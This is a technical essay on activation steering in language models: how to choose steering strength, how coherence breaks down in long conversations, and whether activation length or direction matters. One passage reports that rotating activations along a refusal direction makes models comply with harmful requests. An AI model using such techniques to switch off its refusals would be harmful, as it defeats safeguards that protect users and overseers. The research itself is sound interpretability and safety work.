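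These strengths are raw multipliers, so we can't place them on the relative scale. Steering 16 layers at once also complicates the comparison, because each addition stays in the stream as later ones arrive. The fine-tuned model's activation at layer 15 already differs from the original's by everything that fine-tuning changed up to that point. If each layer contributes a change of one unit in the same direction, the difference at the sixteenth layer is 16 units, but adding the differences for all 16 layers puts $1+2+\dots+16=136$ units into the stream. A strength of 1 would then push 8.5 times as far as the fine-tuning did. Real changes won't line up this neatly, but a strength of 3 is a much harder push at 16 layers than at one.

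Most of the breakdown in this experiment happened while the model's behaviour was still changing substantially. Of the 313 responses, 250 stopped passing between strengths 1 and 3, and the harmful share rose and fell over the same range. The average coherence score fell further between strengths 3 and 5, from 26 to 4, whereas a fully saturated model would have given nearly the same output at both. However, these results don't rule out some overlap between the breakdown and the start of the plateau. In a single layer, going from $\rho=3$ to $\rho=5$ would turn the activation by only 7 degrees, but would also cut the remaining original signal by more than a third.

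#### Long texts break down at strengths that short ones tolerate

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the text became less fluent even though the strength stayed the same. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* also includes 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, at relative strengths of at most 1, chosen on the first reply. Unsteered replies stayed fluent throughout. With difference-of-means vectors, the share of replies with acceptable fluency fell from 65% at the start of the conversations to 13% at the end, as the model got stuck repeating itself. With the filtered vectors, it fell from 98% to 83%.

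The geometric limit can't explain this decline, because the relative strength did not increase. The more likely cause is that the model conditions on its own earlier replies, so any damage in one reply becomes part of the context for the next.

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026), an art project, shows the same feedback without steering. In it, Llama 3.2 3B continued a Joseph Conrad novella endlessly from its own output. When the preceding ten passages were all clean, the judge model rated 82% of the next passages clean. When all ten were degenerate (incoherent, off the story or in a chatbot's voice), it rated only 28% clean.

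Wei and colleagues also steered the model between "calm" and "storm". The judge flagged 65% of passages as degenerate with ordinary steering and 50% without steering. They used raw coefficients and had already excluded settings that did badly on coherence in short tests, so the remaining settings were not extreme. The high unsteered rate shows that a figure for incoherence under steering means little without the same figure for the unsteered model.

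The strength at which text becomes incoherent depends on the vector, on how long the model has been writing, and on whether a person or a model judges the text. In one test, 23 human raters gave the top fluency rating to 77% of responses, while the judge model gave most of the same responses the middle rating. Human readers might therefore accept somewhat stronger steering than the automatic scores suggest.

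In most ordinary uses, coherence probably fails before the plateau. For difference-of-means vectors, a third of replies were already below the fluency standard at the start of the conversations, at strengths no greater than 1, where the next sublayer's input still changes quickly as strength increases. A test that continued to $\rho=10$ and recorded coherence at each step would show whether coherence fails first in a given model.

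The main exception is steering at only one or a few prompt positions, as with the wedding vector in GPT-2 XL. With this kind of steering, the model can remain usable even at strengths well into the plateau.

### Choosing a strength

The procedure in the 2026 comparison reduces the choice of strength to two steps.

1. Measure the length of each token's activation at the steered layer, and scale the vector to a fraction $\rho$ of that length.
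2. Try a range of fractions on sample prompts, and keep the one with the best score for concept and text quality together.

For a vector of length 4 and an activation of length 64, a fraction of 0.6 means $\alpha=0.6\times64/4=9.6$. If another token's activation is twice as long, the same fraction means an $\alpha$ twice as large.

The first step accounts for differences in length between layers, models and tokens. The best fraction still has to be found by search, because it varied from 0.1 to 1.0 among the filtered vectors that did any steering. The search can start at 0.6, which would have been within 0.2 of the chosen value in 121 of the 150 cases. It can stop at $\rho=3$, because the geometry implies that adding more of the same vector beyond that point does little except remove context. If no useful strength has turned up by then, it makes more sense to try another vector or layer.

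The layer is still a separate choice. The researchers fixed one layer per model in advance. The table of angles shows why the best fraction at one layer may not suit another. At equal $\rho_{\text{in}}$, a vector added early makes up a smaller part of the final stream than one added late, at least when the stream keeps growing.

The second step takes little compute, but its result is noisy. AxBench has ten instructions per concept, so testing 11 strengths requires 110 responses, and a few lucky ratings can move the best strength by a step or two. The researchers chose the AxBench strength by its score without testing that choice on separate prompts, so the reported scores are slightly too high.

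A strength chosen on single replies may also be too high for a long conversation. The paper suggests reducing the strength over time in conversations longer than 20 turns, but doesn't test this.

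## If layers read only direction, why does the size of the steered activation matter?

In a pre-norm model, normalization removes the activation's length before each sublayer, so the length doesn't affect the sublayer's output. But that output is then added to the unnormalized stream, where it changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one. Two steered activations that point the same way but differ in length can therefore lead to very different text.

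For the earlier vectors $h=(9,1,3,3)$ and $v=(3,3,-9,-1)$, adding $0.98v$ to $h$ gives $(11.94, 3.94, -5.82, 2.02)$, which has length 14. Shrinking that to the original length of 10 gives $(8.53, 2.81, -4.16, 1.44)$. RMSNorm returns about $(1.71, 0.56, -0.83, 0.29)$ for both, so the next sublayer computes the same output either way. If this output adds 5 to the third coordinate, that coordinate becomes −0.82 in the longer stream and 0.84 in the shorter one, and the sublayer after that receives inputs that point in different directions.

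### The case for keeping the length fixed

Several steering methods rotate the activation instead of adding to it, to preserve its length. Vu and Nguyen propose one such method, Angular Steering, partly to avoid an additive coefficient, which is hard to tune across layers. They also argue that RMSNorm makes direction the basic carrier of features, and that rotation is therefore the natural way to edit a feature.

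They rotate within a fixed plane. One axis, $b_1$, is the direction of the feature, such as refusal. The other, $b_2$, is perpendicular to it and captures how the feature's direction varies from layer to layer. If $h_P$ is the part of $h$ that lies in this plane, moving it to an angle $\theta$ from $b_1$ gives

$$h' = h - h_P + |h_P|\,(\cos\theta\, b_1+\sin\theta\, b_2)$$

The part of the activation outside the plane stays the same. The angle can go all the way round the circle, which isn't possible with addition. As Vu and Nguyen increased $\theta$ from 0 to 360 degrees, their models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing.

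They apply the rotation after each normalization layer, to the copy that a sublayer is about to read. That copy isn't normalized again, so any change in its length would reach the sublayer directly. This is an obvious reason to preserve length, but it doesn't apply to rotating the residual stream itself.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, also rotate in a plane, but *by* an angle instead of *to* one:

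$$h' = \left(I-b_1b_1^\top-b_2b_2^\top+[b_1\ b_2]\,R_\theta\,[b_1\ b_2]^\top\right)h$$

Here $R_\theta$ is the two-dimensional rotation matrix. Angular Steering's formula preserves length, since the part of the vector outside the plane doesn't change and the part inside keeps its length $|h_P|$. They claim that it doesn't preserve length, and that this makes small models incoherent. But their proof shows only that the formula changes the vector at $\theta=0$, and they infer from this that the length must have changed too. If the coordinates in the plane are $(3,4)$, rotating to 0 degrees gives $(5,0)$, a different vector with the same length of 5.

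Dang and Ngo's experiment on length preservation has the same flaw. With the same layers and the same value of $\theta$, Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 74.0% of harmful requests under their formula and 2.9% under Angular Steering's. But $\theta$ is the angle to rotate by in one formula and the angle to rotate to in the other, and they chose its value to suit their own method, so we can't conclude anything about length from the result. Their comparison of layers is more useful, although they tuned the angle for their own choice of layers there too. Rotating only at layers where harmful and harmless prompts fall on opposite sides of the feature direction gave 74.0% compliance, compared with 30.8% for rotating at every layer.

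You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, object to addition because it changes the length by an amount that depends on both the coefficient and the activation's starting angle. Their method moves the activation along the shortest arc toward $v$. With $\varphi$ the angle between $h$ and $v$, and $t$ the fraction of that angle to cover,

$$h'=|h|\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\hat h+\frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\hat v\right)$$

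On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, this raised the average multiple-choice score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 38.2% to 53.2%, while contrastive activation addition raised it to only 40.5%. A combined score for truthful and informative free-form answers rose from 48.2% to 54.6%, compared with 49.7% with contrastive activation addition.

These gains are large, but they may not come from preserving length. Spherical Steering also has a gate that chooses $t$ for each token, leaving activations alone if they already point toward the truthful side and turning the others further. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the same gated rotation and warns that some of its comparisons don't separate the effect of the geometry from that of the gate, because it never ran the rotation without a gate. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), rotation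 did better on a safety measure than a matched additive update, but that update also moved the activations in a different pattern, so length wasn't the only difference.

For any one activation, plain addition with the right $\alpha$ can reach the same direction as the shortest-arc rotation. To test whether length matters, an experimenter has to match the directions and vary only the length.

### Separating direction from length

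Aparin and Gaintseva did this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, a June 2026 study of seven models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took their concepts from four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for positive sentiment, and CivilComments for non-toxic language. For each model and dataset, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 256 pairs of completions and steered every token at 75% of the model's depth. They used one random seed and two splits of the data, so small differences between methods could be noise.

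The probes mentioned earlier support the view that an activation's direction encodes concepts. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, normalizing the activations changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. But a probe shows only where a model stores information about a concept, and length could still affect how well the model uses the rest of the activation.

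The steering experiments address this more directly. They include four ways of moving an activation toward $v$:

- **Plain addition** adds the same $\alpha v$ to every token.
- **Rescaled addition** does the same and then restores each token's original length.
- **Matched addition** picks a separate $\alpha$ for each token so that every steered activation has the same cosine with $v$, and leaves the length as it comes out.
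- **Rotation** gives every token that same cosine but keeps its original length.

Plain and rescaled addition produced very similar task scores and perplexity at every strength tested. (Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so lower is better. Aparin and Gaintseva measured it on 200 Wikipedia passages.) The similarity directly supports the claim that only direction matters, because for a given $\alpha$ the two methods give the next sublayer the same normalized vector at every token.

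A fifth method, which rotates every activation by the same angle, also preserves length. At high strengths it gave much higher perplexity than rescaled addition, so preserving length doesn't guarantee fluent text. One possible reason is that the first token has a massive activation, so adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction, while rotation turns it as far as any other activation.

#### Where length does matter

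The comparison between rotation and matched addition had the opposite result. These two methods also give the next sublayer the same normalized vector, but at high strengths rotation raised perplexity and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, far more than matched addition did.

By the earlier formula for a right-angled start, plain addition that reaches a cosine of $\gamma$ with $v$ lengthens the activation by a factor of

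$$\sqrt{1+\rho^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

For $\gamma=0.7$ this is 1.40, an increase of 40%. The increase is 15% for $\gamma=0.5$ and only 5% for $\gamma=0.3$, so a length effect would be hard to see in weak steering.

Aparin and Gaintseva then varied only the activations' length. They rotated every activation to a fixed cosine and multiplied the result by a number $\beta$ between 0.9 and 1.2. The table gives the average perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

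| Cosine with $v$ | $\beta=0.9$ | $\beta=1.0$ | $\beta=1.1$ | $\beta=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and the longest setting was the best in all 70 runs counted. The result isn't due to the 70-billion-parameter model, which has by far the highest perplexity. With all models weighted equally, leaving it out raises the factor to about 2.0.

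The longer activation improved the text somewhat, but it was still badly damaged, with perplexity more than 80 times its normal value. The improvement was 22% at a cosine of 0.5, which is close to the median best strength in the previous section, and about 1% at 0.3.

Task scores varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths, which Aparin and Gaintseva interpret as evidence that length mainly affects stability. But the gains from steering were also small. At a cosine of 0.7, the average gain over the unsteered model was 4.8 points for the longest activations, about twice the 2.3 points for the shortest. At a cosine of 0.1, the gain was larger for the shortest activations, at 2.0 points compared with 0.8 for the longest.

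These results are hard to reconcile with the near-identical performance of plain and rescaled addition, which also differ only in length. Under plain addition, if the tokens start perpendicular to $v$, an average cosine of 0.7 implies an average length increase of at least 40%, because tokens that turn more than average gain disproportionately in length. Rescaling should therefore have mattered at least as much as it did for matched addition.

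Aparin and Gaintseva point to the uneven turning of tokens as the main difference between the fixed-strength methods, but that doesn't explain why length matters for one pair and not the other. The fixed strengths may have been weaker in practice. Aparin and Gaintseva calibrated $\alpha$ to reach a given average cosine on their evaluation activations, and the same $\alpha$ may have turned the Wikipedia passages less. Measuring the cosine and length of every token in those passages would show whether it did.

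### What a longer stream changes

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length partly determines its representational capacity. On this hypothesis, adding a strong concept without increasing the length leaves less room for everything else the model needs to represent at that token, and a modest increase in length would make more room.

When the cosine is 0.7 and the unsteered activation, perpendicular to the steering vector, has length 1, the parts of the residual stream have the following lengths.

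| | Concept part | Original part | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Rotation, 20% longer | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| Matched addition | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The original part does get longer, as the hypothesis requires, but the next normalization divides by the total length. The next sublayer therefore receives the original part at 71% of its usual size in all three cases.

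Length can act only through what later sublayers add. Let $y$ be the steered activation and $F_k$ the output of the $k$-th later sublayer. Because RMSNorm ignores scale,

$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big(\beta y+\sum_k F_k\Big)=\mathrm{Norm}\Big(y+\frac1\beta\sum_k F_k\Big)$$

The same identity holds at each intermediate normalization, where the sum includes only the outputs up to that point. Therefore, when the experimenter scales every token, as in this study, and $\epsilon$ is ignored, making the activation 20% longer gives the same predictions as keeping its original length in a model whose later sublayer outputs are all 17% smaller. This equivalence also holds for Gemma 2, whose sublayers also read normalized input.

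Suppose the later outputs sum to a vector that is perpendicular to the steered activation and as long as that activation is at $\beta=1$. Adding this vector turns the stream by 45 degrees at $\beta=1$, by 40 degrees at $\beta=1.2$, and by 36 degrees at 1.40, the value for matched addition.

The arithmetic of pre-norm explains how length can have an effect, but not why weaker later outputs should improve the text. There are at least two plausible reasons. Strong steering gives the later sublayers inputs unlike any in training, so their outputs may be harmful, and weakening them would limit the damage. Alternatively, the outputs may be fine in themselves but too large relative to the original part of the activation, which rotation has shrunk to 71% of its size, so they obscure the context it carries. This second explanation is a version of the capacity hypothesis that is compatible with pre-norm.

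The results at a cosine of 0.1 fit the arithmetic well. With so little steering, the later sublayers should work almost normally, so reducing their outputs should do some harm. Perplexity was slightly worse at $\beta=1.2$ than at 1.0, and the gain in task score was smaller. The capacity hypothesis, as Aparin and Gaintseva state it, does not explain why a longer activation would hurt.

The results at 0.5 lean slightly toward harmful outputs. If the only problem were that the original part had shrunk, the best length should be close to the one that restores it. That length is $\beta=1.15$ when the activation starts at a right angle to the steering direction, and less for any other starting angle, so lengths of 1.1 and 1.2 should do about equally well. But 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in 62 of 70 runs. This is weak evidence, because the best length could lie above 1.15 for other reasons.

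#### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The identity above guarantees that leaving the steered activation at its original length and dividing every later sublayer's output by 1.2 gives the same improvement as lengthening the activation. If length itself provided capacity, the division shouldn't help. Since the result is guaranteed, running the experiment would only check that the code was correct.

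A better experiment would first run the text without steering and record each later sublayer's output. The steered run would then use these recorded outputs in place of new ones, once with $\beta=1$ and once with $\beta=1.2$. If harmful later outputs cause the damage, replacing them should remove most of it, and the extra length should no longer help. The extra length should still help if the problem is that later outputs swamp the context, because the recorded outputs are just as large relative to the shrunken original part.

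This study steered at only one depth, so varying the steered layer would also be informative. With steering after the last block, no later block adds to the activation, and the final normalization removes its length completely. Any effect of $\beta$ should therefore disappear.

The cosine with $v$ captures only part of the activation's direction. In one test, Aparin and Gaintseva held the cosine and the length constant and tilted the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which raised perplexity by about 22%. Two methods that reach the same cosine and length can therefore still have different effects if one disturbs the original content more.

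### Gemma's uneven lengths

Norm preservation would be easier to justify if all activations in a layer had roughly the same length, because a steered activation could then have a clearly abnormal length. This is nearly true in the Llama and Qwen models at the last prompt token, where the standard deviation of the length at the steered layer is only 6% to 9% of the mean. In Gemma 2 9B, the ratio is 53%, and it ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers, depending on the kind of text.

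Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to Gemma's normalization of sublayer outputs. That is plausible, but Gemma 2 9B is the only model in the study with this design, so other differences between the families could be responsible. The gap is also much smaller on generated tokens, where the figure is 21% for Gemma and 11% to 16% for the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. (The base version of Llama 3.1 8B reaches 90% there.)

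Length-only probes did no better on Gemma than on the other models, but variation in activation length does affect steering. If the average length is 100 and we add a perpendicular vector of length 100 at the last token of every prompt, the vector turns a Gemma activation by 65 degrees when it is one standard deviation shorter than average and by 33 degrees when it is one standard deviation longer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the standard deviation is 8% of the average, the angles are 47 and 43 degrees.

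Setting the angle separately for each token, by rotation or matched addition, fixes this. If steering preserves each activation's length, the tokens' activations still differ in length afterwards. In Gemma, output normalization gives later sublayers' outputs a roughly fixed size, so those outputs will still turn a short activation much further than a long one. A single value of $\beta$ for all tokens may therefore work less well in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen.
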